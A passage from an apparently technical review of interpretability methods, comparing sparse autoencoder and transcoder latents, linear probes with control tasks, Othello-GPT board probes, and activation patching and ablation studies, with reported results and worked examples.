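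Single-layer and cross-layer transcoders can also lead to different theories of what a model does. Gemma 2 2B has memorised the MIT software licence and predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". With single-layer transcoders, Lange and colleagues found a general group of latents for present-tense verbs working alongside latents for words about selling. The verb latents fired on 11 of 20 new prompts containing lists of such verbs and on none of 20 controls, and suppressing them made the model predict "selling". The cross-layer graph had no counterpart to the verb latents and suggested pure memorisation.

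Steering along these directions changes the verb form in the original model, so an explanation without them is probably incomplete, but the model may not normally compute "sell" through them. Lange and colleagues accept that the cross-layer graph could be right in this case and that the intermediate step might be an artifact of the single-layer transcoders.

### What an unmatched latent could be

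A latent with no neuron match is not necessarily an artifact. The evidence suggests at least five possibilities:

| Possible source | Example or evidence | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A combination of a few neurons | "Red" in Gemma 3 4B | Model fact if later layers use the combination as a unit, otherwise an equivalent description |
| A feature spread over many neurons | Possibly bigrams | Model fact if interventions confirm it |
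| A segment of a curve | Possibly some line-position latents | Equivalent description |
| A frequent pattern in the dictionary's training data | Olah's repeated input | Instrument artifact |
| A remnant of the random starting direction | TopK latents that barely moved | Instrument artifact |

Pure noise is unlikely to explain most of the unmatched latents. In the public Gemma transcoder at layer 22, when a latent fired, its closest neuron was among the 128 most active neurons 63% of the time, against a chance level of about 1%. This average includes neuron-matched latents, but they are a small part of the dictionary. Many unmatched latents therefore seem to depend on particular neurons, even though their weights do not copy those neurons.

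The more than 50,000 JumpReLU latents that recur without a neuron match are the best place to look for features spread over several neurons. They reappear when training starts from a new random initialization, so they cannot be remnants of the old one. They could still reflect patterns that are frequent in the training text, since both runs used the same text, and it would be useful to retrain on different text next. An ablation should then remove these latents both alone and together with nearby neuron-matched ones, because in the addition case the 24 weaker latents appeared to have no effect until the other 63 were removed.

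## What a probe can confirm or refute

SAEs and transcoders have different training targets, but both must describe each input with few latents, which produces absorption. A linear probe is trained on labels without a sparsity objective, so absorption cannot make it miss the first letter of "snake". The random seed also matters much less for a probe, because logistic regression with an L2 penalty has a single best solution for a given training set, and every run that reaches it gives the same direction.

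This makes a probe a useful second instrument, although probes and dictionaries are both used to find directions in the same activations. A probe also has its own errors, most of which come from the labels.

### Correlated properties

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained probes to tell human writing from ChatGPT's. One SAE latent separated the two with an AUC of 0.82, but it fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. In this dataset, the AI texts were more likely to end in a full stop and the human texts in a space. A logistic regression on the raw activations had picked up the same cue. On 2.8 million tokens of other text, it responded most strongly to punctuation. Neither result was good evidence that the model represents authorship, even though the two instruments agreed.

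Labels may also describe the text rather than the model. "This is spam" and "the model takes this for spam" are different properties, because a model can misjudge an email. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, asked the model whether each email was spam and kept only those it judged correctly. This removes labels that contradict the model's judgement, but the remaining labels fit both properties, so the probe still can't distinguish between the two.

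### Control tasks

A flexible probe can learn a task from its training examples even if the activations do little more than identify the word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They trained probes to read parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary one of the 45 tags at random and used that tag wherever the word occurred. Grammar is no help here, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They then computed

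$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are equally accurate on the real task, but the large nonlinear one learns random tags almost as well, so its accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Comparing selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse a claim about which layer best encodes the information. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer gave higher accuracy simply because probes can read the word's identity from it more easily.

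Researchers still use control tasks, adapted to the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could score well by using position alone. The control shuffles the labels among states at the same position. The real probes' AUC was higher than the controls' by an average of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

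Low selectivity does not prove that a probe has merely memorised. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe reached 74.5% accuracy on random tags, making it the least selective of those compared, but other tests suggested that it relied less on memorisation. The paper questions the assumption that activations cannot contain the answers to a control task. This objection has some merit, because control accuracy depends partly on how easily a probe can identify the word, which is a property of the activations.

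A simpler safeguard for the first-letter probe is to test it only on words that were not in its training set. The probe cannot have memorised labels for those words, so its accuracy on random labels would fall to chance.

### Othello-GPT and the choice of labels

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on 64 squares, and each move turns some of the opponent's discs to the player's colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million random legal games to predict a legal next move from only the list of moves so far. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time.

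Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified at least 20.4% of squares, not much better than the 26.7% on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer reduced the error to 1.7%, compared with about 25% on the untrained network. These results suggested that the model represents the board, but not linearly.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) used the same network but relabelled each disc as "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent.

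| Probe | Labels | Accuracy at the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

A little algebra explains the difference. Let $c$ be 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let $s$ be 1 if black is to move and −1 if white is. The disc is "mine" when $m = cs$ equals 1. Suppose the activation contains $m$ and $s$ along separate directions. A linear probe can read $m$ directly, but the colour is the product $c = ms$. Black discs lie at $(m, s) = (1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$, white discs at the other two corners of the square, and no straight line separates the two pairs. Two ReLU units are enough, however:

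$$ms = \text{ReLU}(m+s) + \text{ReLU}(-m-s) - 1.$$

The linear probe's 75% accuracy also makes sense. According to Li and colleagues, always answering "empty" is right about 53% of the time. A probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of the rest would score about 53 + 47/2, or 76.5%. The linear probe apparently detected which squares had discs but learned almost nothing about their colour.

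*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe works with the new labels even on a one-layer version of the model. Othello-GPT's representation of the board is therefore a fact about the model, and the apparent nonlinearity was an artifact of the labels. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one labelling into the other, but a linear probe can recover only the new one.

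### Latents as inputs to a probe

If latents correspond to the concepts a model uses, a probe trained on a few of them should need less data and work better on new kinds of text than a probe trained on the raw activation. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 classification datasets, mainly with Gemma 2 9B. For each dataset, they selected the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to them.

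To avoid picking a winner after seeing the test results, the study used validation data to choose the best of five ordinary methods for each dataset, then repeated the selection with SAE probes included. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe was selected for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average test performance fell slightly.

SAE probes had no consistent advantage in the harder conditions either, although the researchers had expected them to help there. The researchers cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5%, and flipped up to half of the labels. They also changed the test text, for instance by translating it, and SAE probes then often did worse than plain logistic regression. One latent for the phrase "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on French ones, because it never fired on the French phrase. A label such as "mentions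 of living rooms" was therefore too broad for it.

An earlier study by Anthropic researchers found that SAE probes slightly outperformed baseline probes, and Kantamneni and colleagues show how a weak baseline can produce such a result. When both kinds of probe used only the last token, SAE probes won on 2.2% of datasets. They won on 19.6% when they could use each latent's maximum over the whole text while the baseline still used only the last token. When the baseline could also use the whole text, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%.

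In one case, a latent did better than a probe because the latent was not trained on labels. The test used CoLA, a standard collection of sentences that people have marked as grammatical or not. In a sample of these sentences, a majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels. On the disputed sentences, a single latent for ungrammatical text matched the vote more often than the probe, a logistic regression trained on the original labels. Across all sentences, the two were about equally accurate.

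In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported similar results for detecting harmful intent in requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The test set included jailbreaks (wordings meant to get around a model's refusals) that were absent from the training data. A linear probe on the raw activations still had an AUC of 0.999 on this set. The best single SAE latent could not fit even the training data. About 20 latents together could, but they did distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

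These comparisons confound the quality of the dictionary with the restriction to a few latents. Smith and colleagues separated the two by training an unrestricted linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction. It scored 0.002 lower than a probe on the raw activations for familiar kinds of prompt and 0.048 lower for new ones, so the SAE had lost some relevant information. They had also used SAE latents to find and remove a flaw in their data, which was that only the harmless prompts contained questions. Removing it probably helped the linear probe too.

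The interpretability researcher Sam Marks objects that even a perfect dictionary might not give sparse probes an advantage, because a classifier that depends on only a few concepts doesn't necessarily generalise better. Smith and colleagues also think that "harmful intent", as their datasets define it, may not be a simple combination of the model's concepts. The results are therefore good evidence that current SAEs are poor classifiers, but only moderate evidence that they miss the model's features.

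### What a probe's weights do not measure

A latent with a large weight in a probe may not be important. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested weight as a measure of importance using sentiment probes on the latents of a GPT-2 small SAE. They compared the weights with SHAP, which averages an input's contribution to a prediction over every order in which the inputs could be added, and with two gradient-based methods. In a nonlinear probe on 116 latents, the size of a latent's weights had a rank correlation of at most 0.04 with any of the three methods, while the methods correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80.

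The linear probe's weights still have some use. Xie and Al-Moubayed also steered each latent and measured how GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" changed. The weights predicted the direction of the change fairly well (0.41), while SHAP did not (−0.05). SHAP better predicted the size of the change (0.26 against 0.10).

SHAP's failure on direction may come from the way the study averaged it. For a linear probe, the averaged score of latent $j$ is

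$$\text{SHAP}_j = w_j\,(\bar{x}_j - \mu_j),$$

where $w_j$ is the weight, $\bar{x}_j$ the latent's mean activation on the test sentences and $\mu_j$ its mean on 100 background sentences. Both sets are random samples of the same reviews, so the difference is mostly sampling noise and its sign is close to chance. Similar averaging may have weakened the correlations in the nonlinear probe. The study also covers only one model, SAE, layer and task. The safer lesson is that weights and attributions both describe the probe, and how GPT-2 itself uses a latent is a separate matter.

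### Four combinations of results

| Probe | Dictionary | What it supports | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found | Found | The activation carries the property or a close correlate, and at least one latent tracks it | ChatGPT's writing, where both had found punctuation |
| Found | Not found | The information is present; the dictionary missed it, absorbed it or spread it over many latents | The first letter of "short"; harmful intent |
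| Not found | Found | The labels, their coding or the probe's form may be at fault, or the latent tracks something else | In part, the mislabelled CoLA sentences |
| Not found | Not found | Weak evidence of absence, and only if both instruments pass a positive control | None established here |

When both instruments find a property, the result is stronger if they used different text, because a shared dataset can cause the same error in both. Even then, a latent that tracks the property may not be the unit the model uses for it, as the bigram results showed.

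If a probe finds a feature but no single SAE latent does, the next step is to try several latents together. An Othello board has 192 possible square states, three for each square. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models* describes an earlier search that found accurate single latents for only 33 of them. It tests instead whether the latents as a group can reconstruct the board. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, report that both SAEs and probes can decode the board. The SAE's apparent failure was thus partly a result of requiring one latent per state. If a group of latents still falls short, a probe on the SAE's reconstruction shows whether the SAE has lost the information.

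A latent can also succeed where a linear probe fails because the latent's encoder includes a nonlinearity, which helps when two rare features share one dimension. A more ordinary cause of the probe's failure is a shortage of examples. With ten or fewer positive examples, Tyagi and Heimersheim raised the AUC of their best spam probes by an average of 0.045 just by adding many more negative examples.

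A property may be present even when neither instrument detects it. In Othello-GPT, a researcher with only a linear probe and the labels "black" and "white" would have missed the colours of the discs. Before accepting a null result, it makes sense to try another way of labelling the property and a small nonlinear probe with a control task, and to check that the same method detects a known property with equally few examples.

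### Present but unused

Information about a property is absent from an activation if no function of the activation predicts the property better than chance. A single probe that beats chance on new data therefore refutes a claim of absence, no matter how many dictionaries lack a matching latent. Beating chance is easy, though, since many properties of the input can be read even from untrained networks. The test data must also separate the property from its correlates, because otherwise the probe may be detecting only a correlate, such as punctuation.

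Use is a claim about the later layers, which the probe never examines. Suppose they read the activation $x$ only through a matrix $W$, and the probe's direction $w$ satisfies $Ww = 0$. Then for any number $\alpha$,

$$W(x + \alpha w) = Wx, \qquad w \cdot (x + \alpha w) = w \cdot x + \alpha \lVert w \rVert^2.$$

Moving the activation along $w$ can change the probe's answer by any amount while leaving the model's output exactly the same. Even perfect accuracy can't rule this out, because accuracy depends only on $x$ and the labels.

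Cao and colleagues infer that a model can have a readable board and still rely on memorised sequences. They cite a finding about a version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games, which predicts a move after one opening but rejects the same move after another opening that leads to the same board. However, the board was less readable in that version than in the original, and Li and colleagues' nonlinear probes misread at least 9.4% of its squares.

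In the version trained on random games, Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of a game, the legal moves were often readable at an earlier layer than the complete board. The model may therefore have a second way to find legal moves. To test whether the model uses the board at all, they had to intervene on its activations. Adding the probe's directions made the model predict the moves that would be legal on the altered board, with an average of 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 without the intervention.

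## Patching and ablation as a check without a dictionary

The Othello intervention moved activations along a probe's directions, so any error in the probe would also have affected the intervention. Activation patching can avoid this dependence by swapping a component's whole output between two prompts, which requires no trained dictionary or chosen direction.

### One experiment in numbers

Much of the evidence about patching comes from one task, indirect object identification (IOI). After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small predicts "Mary". Wang and colleagues (2023) traced this ability to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Among them, name mover heads copy a name to the output, and S-inhibition heads make the name movers attend less to the repeated name.

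Suppose a researcher wants to measure the contribution of one name mover. The clean prompt is the sentence above, and the corrupted prompt has three different names, so no name repeats. The metric is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". With invented numbers, the runs might look like this:

| Run | Prompt | Source of the head's output | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | Clean | 3.2 |
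| Corrupted | Corrupted | Corrupted | 0.2 |
| Denoising patch | Corrupted | Clean | 1.7 |
| Noising patch | Clean | Corrupted | 2.9 |

The denoising patch restores (1.7 − 0.2)/(3.2 − 0.2), or 50%, of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs. The noising patch removes (3.2 − 2.9)/3.0, or 10%. The head therefore looks five times as important under denoising as under noising.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that this discrepancy measures an interaction between the head and the rest of the model. Let $Y$ be the logit difference, with a first subscript for the prompt and a second for the source of the head's output ($c$ for clean, $k$ for corrupted). Then

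$$\text{noising effect} - \text{denoising effect} = Y_{cc} - Y_{ck} - Y_{kc} + Y_{kk}.$$

In the example this is 3.2 − 2.9 − 1.7 + 0.2 = −1.2. It would be zero if the head added the same amount whatever the other components were doing.

Measured effects can be just as lopsided. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a denoising effect of 2.575 logits and a noising effect of 0.294 for head 9 in layer 9, a name mover. This head ranks first among the 144 heads by denoising and twelfth by noising. Nine earlier heads that help detect the repeated name show the opposite pattern. All nine rank in the top 26 by noising, but only one does by denoising, because their output is of little use when the rest of the model is processing a prompt without a repeated name.

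Both vectors in a whole-activation patch come from the model, so there is no reconstruction error, and repeating the experiment gives the same number apart from rounding. But a head's output may encode several properties, and the patch transfers every property that differs between the two prompts. Researchers can only isolate a property by choosing the prompts well and adding controls. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026), for example, requires a patch to outperform two controls: the same heads patched from a prompt with the same rule but different random tokens, and an equal number of randomly chosen heads from outside the circuit.

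### Choices that shape the result

The corrupted prompt determines which heads a patch can detect. If the researcher swaps the two names instead of introducing three new ones, both prompts contain a repeated name, so heads that detect repetition, such as induction heads, probably differ less between them. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that noising ranks none of the circuit's four induction heads in the top 26 with swapped names, but ranks one of them second with new names. Swapping the names brings the noising and denoising rankings closer together (a rank correlation of 0.919, against 0.509 with new names), but misses part of the circuit.

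Researchers normally choose the token position. But they usually ablate an SAE latent at the token where it is most active, which depends on the dictionary. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, matched latents between six public Gemma dictionaries. For any two dictionaries, only 30 to 48% of matched latents were most active at the same token, so comparing their ablation effects would usually have meant comparing effects at different tokens.

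Noël trained six SAEs from the same initial weights, changing one training choice in each, and ablated the same latents in all of them. When Noël ablated each latent at the tokens where it was most active in that SAE, disagreement between SAEs about particular latents accounted for 7.6% of the variance in ablation effects on Gemma 2 2B and 11.9% on Gemma 3 1B. When the ablations used the same tokens for every SAE, these figures fell to 0.0% and 2.4%. A different rule for picking the shared tokens gave 6.3% on Gemma 3 1B, so the size of the reduction depends somewhat on the rule.

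A much larger part of the variance, 67.4%, lay between tokens for the same latent. A single ablation score is therefore weak evidence about the latent in general. More text does not help, because it adds tokens on which two SAEs can differ. As the evaluation text grew sixteenfold, the share of latents with the same strongest token in two SAEs fell from 18.1% to 10.0% on Gemma 2 2B. The controlled comparison covers only latents that fire in all six SAEs at a common token, which were 55% of those tested on one model and 35% on the other.

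Changing the metric can reverse a conclusion drawn from the same data. Noël compared the rarest latents of a trained dictionary with equally rare latents of a random one. Ablating the trained latents changed the model's predictions about 0.7 times as much as ablating the random ones. Dividing each effect by the size of the edit raised the ratio to about 1.7. Counting changed answers can also lead to a different conclusion than averaging logits. A patch that lowers the logit difference from 3.2 to 0.4 removes 88% of it, but the model still answers "Mary", so the patch has no effect when measured by changed answers.

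### What an ablation puts in place of the signal

An ablation also has to write some value in place of the original. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all such values on one scale. They take two prompts with opposite answers. Let $m$ be the midpoint of a component's two activations, and $\Delta$ the other prompt's activation minus this one's. Overwriting the activation with $v$ gives the dose

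$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}.$$

A dose of 1 leaves the component unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the two prompts, and −1 inserts the other prompt's value.

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false counterpart, so the midpoint $m$ is 4. Setting the neuron to zero on the true statement gives a dose of 2 × 4/(−4) = −2, which pushes the activation well past its value on the false statement. On the false statement, the dose is 2 × 4/4 = +2, so an ablation meant to remove the neuron's signal doubles it. Replacing the activation with the dataset average works better for typical pairs but can fail badly when the two activations are close together. For example, if the average is 4 and the activations are 5.2 and 4.8, the dose on the first prompt is −5.

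Ablation results are also hard to interpret because other components seem to compensate for the loss. Wang and colleagues found backup name movers that took over when they ablated the main ones. McGrath and colleagues (2023) saw similar compensation between layers of the language model Chinchilla 7B and called it the Hydra effect. Rushing and Nanda later attributed part of such self-repair to the normalisation step and part to a few neurons, and thought a single explanation unlikely.

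Ahmad and colleagues argue that there is one, and that nothing is being repaired. They studied how four chat models judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, carried slightly more than half of the effect on the answer. They then varied the dose on the core and measured the contribution $E$ of each of 81 other directions to the correct answer. For 68 of them, a straight line fitted well for doses between −1 and 1:

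$$E = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda.$$

$\gamma$ was negative for 52 of the 68 directions. A direction with negative $\gamma$ counteracts the core's effect, but less so as the researcher removes the core's signal. One neuron in Gemma 2 9B contributed −2.1 in the unmodified model and reached +3.9 under stronger interventions. An experimenter who compares only the intact and ablated models would conclude that this neuron had started compensating for the ablation.

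The straight line is good evidence against a backup that switches on at a threshold. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the effects of two further doses, with an $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. But the evidence comes from one question format and one token, and Ahmad and colleagues chose directions whose output weights matched words about truth and falsity. On the IOI task, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same linear law, all with negative slopes.

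Ablating components one at a time understates the importance of backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked GPT-2 small's heads by the effect of ablating each one alone, and this ranking separated eight documented backup heads from the rest with an AUC of only 0.60. Ranking heads by how much their effect grew after the main name movers were removed raised the AUC to 0.94. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves for an idealised model that this kind of redundancy can make patching and ablation disagree.

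"Backup" may also cover several kinds of behaviour. Vaidyanathan and colleagues report that ablating the main name movers raised the noising effect of one backup head from 0.05 to 0.31 logits and turned another from harmful (−0.36) to helpful (+0.24). Both changes would fit a negative slope, but three of the four backup heads that most resemble name movers hardly changed.

Interactions between components can make a larger ablation do less damage than a smaller one. Ablating the 26 heads of the IOI circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads contribute 1.44 logits towards the right name when the circuit is intact, but 1.08 logits towards the wrong name when it is ablated.

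### Patching only part of an activation

To find out which property in an activation matters, researchers often patch only one direction. They usually find that direction with distributed alignment search, which uses gradient descent to find one whose patch changes the output in the desired way. The experiment then depends on a trained instrument again, which started a dispute in 2023.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can work through a path that the model doesn't normally use. The misleading direction combines two others:

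$$v = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\left(v_{\text{disconnected}} + v_{\text{dormant}}\right).$$

The two prompts have different activations along $v_{\text{disconnected}}$, which cannot affect the output. They have the same activation along $v_{\text{dormant}}$, although changing it could affect the output. Patching along $v$ adds half of the difference along the disconnected direction to the activation along the dormant one.

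Their smallest example is a network that copies its input $x$. Its three hidden units have the values $x$, 0 and $x$, and the output is 0 times the first, plus 2 times the second, plus the third. The input therefore reaches the output only through the third unit. The table shows the results of patching from a run with $x=5$ into a run with $x=1$.

| Patched part | Hidden values | Output |
|---|---|---|
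| Nothing | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Third unit | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |
| First two units, completely | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
| First two units, only along their diagonal | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |

The diagonal patch produces exactly the output for $x=5$, although the first two units contribute nothing on any ordinary input. Fully patching both units exposes the problem, because the output stays at 1.

In GPT-2 small, Makelov and colleagues found a direction of this kind in an MLP layer that contributes almost nothing to the IOI task. Patching along it made the layer appear to encode the order of the names. They expect similar directions in most MLP layers between two components exchanging information. They do not reject the method as a whole, because they also found a direction in the residual stream that passed further tests.

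Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion" and to the test for it. The test keeps only the part of a direction that can affect the output through the next weights, and checks whether the patch still works. They calculate that in the copying network even the third unit, which is the correct answer, fails this test, because the patch raises the output only to 1.8 instead of 5.

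This calculation assumes the remaining part is left shorter than length 1. If the researcher rescales it to length 1, as Wu and colleagues say the original implementation did, the third unit passes with an output of 5. But the diagonal direction then passes too, because both directions have the same readable part. The test therefore cannot distinguish the right direction from the wrong one in this network with either scaling.

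Wu and colleagues also object to the metric. Makelov and colleagues had relied on the average change in the logit difference, which can be substantial even if few answers change. In the GPT-2 experiment, patches in the MLP layers switched the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases, while the model solves the task 91.6% of the time. Wu and colleagues regard such a low rate as a failure to find anything.

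The two sides partly want different things from an explanation. A direction that reliably controls the output is useful for steering even if it works through a dormant path, but it is misleading as evidence of how the model normally solves the task, because no ordinary input would activate that path. A sensible precaution is to patch the whole component as well, and to be suspicious of the direction if patching it has the expected effect but patching the component does not.

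### What patching one site at a time leaves open

Circuit explanations combine effects measured one component at a time, which assumes that a head's measured effect stays the same after another head changes. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) shows why single patches cannot test this assumption.

Let head A feed head B, and summarise their outputs as numbers $a$ and $b$. In the clean run both are 0, and B normally computes $b = 0.5a$. Suppose two theories of the output differ only by the term $a(b - 0.5a)$. Patching one head at a time can't distinguish them, whatever values are used. For example, patching A to 2 makes B recompute to 1, so the term is 2 × (1 − 1) = 0. Patching B to 4 leaves $a$ at 0, so the term is again 0. Patching both heads to these values at once makes the term 2 × (4 − 1) = 6, so the theories predict different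 outputs.

The problem grows with the number of components. A cubic polynomial in two variables has 10 coefficients. When the connection between the two heads is a straight line, as here, single patches determine only 7 of the 10 independent combinations of these coefficients, leaving 30% undetermined. With five heads, they determine 16 of 56, leaving 71.4% undetermined. Connections in real models are not exactly straight, so single patches do carry some information about the remaining combinations. But in 171 of 185 runs on GPT-2 small and two Qwen models, the predicted interaction was more than ten times as visible, in mean square, when Kadu and colleagues patched both sites together as when they patched one at a time.

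Their remedy is to run the missing combinations. Let $Y(u, v)$ be the logit difference when A's output is $u$ and B's is $v$, with 0 standing for the clean output. The four-point contrast is

$$T(u,v) = Y(u,v) - Y(u,0) - Y(0,v) + Y(0,0).$$

It is zero if B's effect carries over unchanged. Ordinary patching gives only the last two terms. The other two require holding B's output fixed while A changes.

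Kadu and colleagues applied this to S-inhibition heads (A) and name movers (B) in the IOI circuit. In the median run, changing the S-inhibition head altered the name mover's effect by 2.62% of its typical size (root mean square over 256 combinations of outputs). The largest deviation for a single combination within a run was typically 17.4%. A preregistered repeat on 24 new prompts met both criteria for a small contrast in all eight sentence templates. The planned comparison with heads outside the circuit failed because most of those heads' contrasts were too close to rounding error.

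This near-additivity is compatible with the large interactions that Vaidyanathan and colleagues found on the same task, because the two experiments hold different things fixed. Kadu and colleagues force the name mover's output, so their test excludes any influence of the S-inhibition head on what the name mover writes, which is the main effect that Wang and colleagues had proposed. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compare the effect of patching one head when everything else runs on the clean prompt with its effect when everything else runs on the corrupted prompt. The two heads' outputs can therefore add up almost perfectly at the end even though one head strongly affects what the other writes.

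A single-patch fit would not have predicted the small contrast. When Kadu and colleagues fitted a cubic model to the single patches, its predictions of $T$ were off by a median of 7.45 logits, compared with 0.010 for simply predicting zero. Their checklist for patching studies follows from such failures:

- State which mechanisms are under consideration, and in which coordinates, before using any outputs to adjust them.
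- Record the internal states that the patches reach, as well as the outputs.
- Use the same range of patch strengths when comparing designs. In their own data, joint patching seemed to miss something that single patching detected in 105 of 185 runs, and matching the ranges reduced this to 9.
- Check a fitted model against joint patches that it was not fitted to.
- Run the four-point contrast before claiming that an effect carries over, and repeat it with a different batch size to measure rounding error.
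- Base the statistics on heads, prompts or templates, since patches that share a donor prompt are not independent.

### Faithfulness depends on how the rest is removed

Miller and colleagues (2024) pointed out how much a circuit's faithfulness score depends on how researchers ablate everything outside it. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) give a recent example in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, where Pythia models had to copy a word that had followed the same five-word sequence earlier in the prompt. They started with the connections common to all their circuits and measured how much accuracy improved when they added the connections found for only one type of input.

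| Replacement for ablated connections | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M | Pythia-1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value from a corrupted prompt | +0.304 | +0.450 | +0.756 |
| Average over corrupted prompts | +0.401 | +0.361 | +0.141 |
| Zero | +0.127 | +0.001 | +0.004 |

The same connections look essential to the largest model under one method and useless under another. Zero ablation disrupts the larger models so badly that their accuracy falls almost to chance with or without the additional connections. The bottom row is therefore very weak evidence about whether those connections matter.

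The definition of "outside the circuit" also affects the result. A strict test keeps only the selected connections, but many studies keep every outgoing connection of any component that has at least one selected. For the common core in Pythia-1.4B, accuracy was 0.85 higher under the looser test than under the strict one, on a scale from 0 to 1.

### When different circuits are one mechanism

Even a perfectly faithful circuit may not be the only one. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough to check every possible circuit. In one network, which had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, they found 85 circuits that each reproduced the network's answers perfectly. When they labelled the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, an average of 535.8 labellings fitted its activations, for a total of 45,543 across all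 85 circuits.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for places in the network that could implement them. Both algorithms fitted, in 159 ways altogether, and in each case swapping neural activations had exactly the effect that the algorithm predicted.

As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first method and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first method. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because it left fewer spare neurons. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

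These counts probably overstate how many different mechanisms there are. The search counted every subnetwork that gave the right answers, so two circuits could differ only by a connection that doesn't affect those answers. The two XOR algorithms are a harder case because both passed an intervention test. But each test involved only that algorithm's own variables. Testing whether one algorithm correctly predicts the effect of an intervention on the other's variables might distinguish them.

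Méloux and colleagues leave open whether an explanation has to be unique. Several explanations may work equally well for prediction or control, but a perfect fit to the data is not enough to show which algorithm a network runs when a rival explanation also fits.

Bayat Makou and colleagues studied the question in language models by varying how common the words in the copying task were. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with ACDC, an automated method that removes every connection whose ablation barely changes the output. Circuits for rare and common words differed, but most of the difference came from repeating the extraction on new examples. In Pythia-1.4B, two circuits for words of different frequency shared on average 36.6% of their combined connections, compared with 38.5% for two circuits for words of the same frequency.

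The circuits were also largely interchangeable. Connections found for only one frequency range improved accuracy on the other ranges 81 to 97% as much as on their own range. In all models but the smallest, the connections present in at least three of the five conditions alone recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy. A circuit from one extraction worked about as well on the examples used for another extraction as on its own.

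In Pythia-1.4B, however, rare-word circuits reached 92.1% accuracy on common words, while common-word circuits reached only 71.7% on rare ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to circuit size, because the rare-word circuits were larger and contained most of the common-word circuits' connections. On a second task, subject–verb agreement, the rare-word circuits were not consistently larger and the asymmetry mostly reversed, which supports their explanation.

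Failing to find separate mechanisms would mean little if the method could not detect them. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. In six of these models, direct ablations confirmed that the two behaviors used different components, and the circuit comparison detected the difference.

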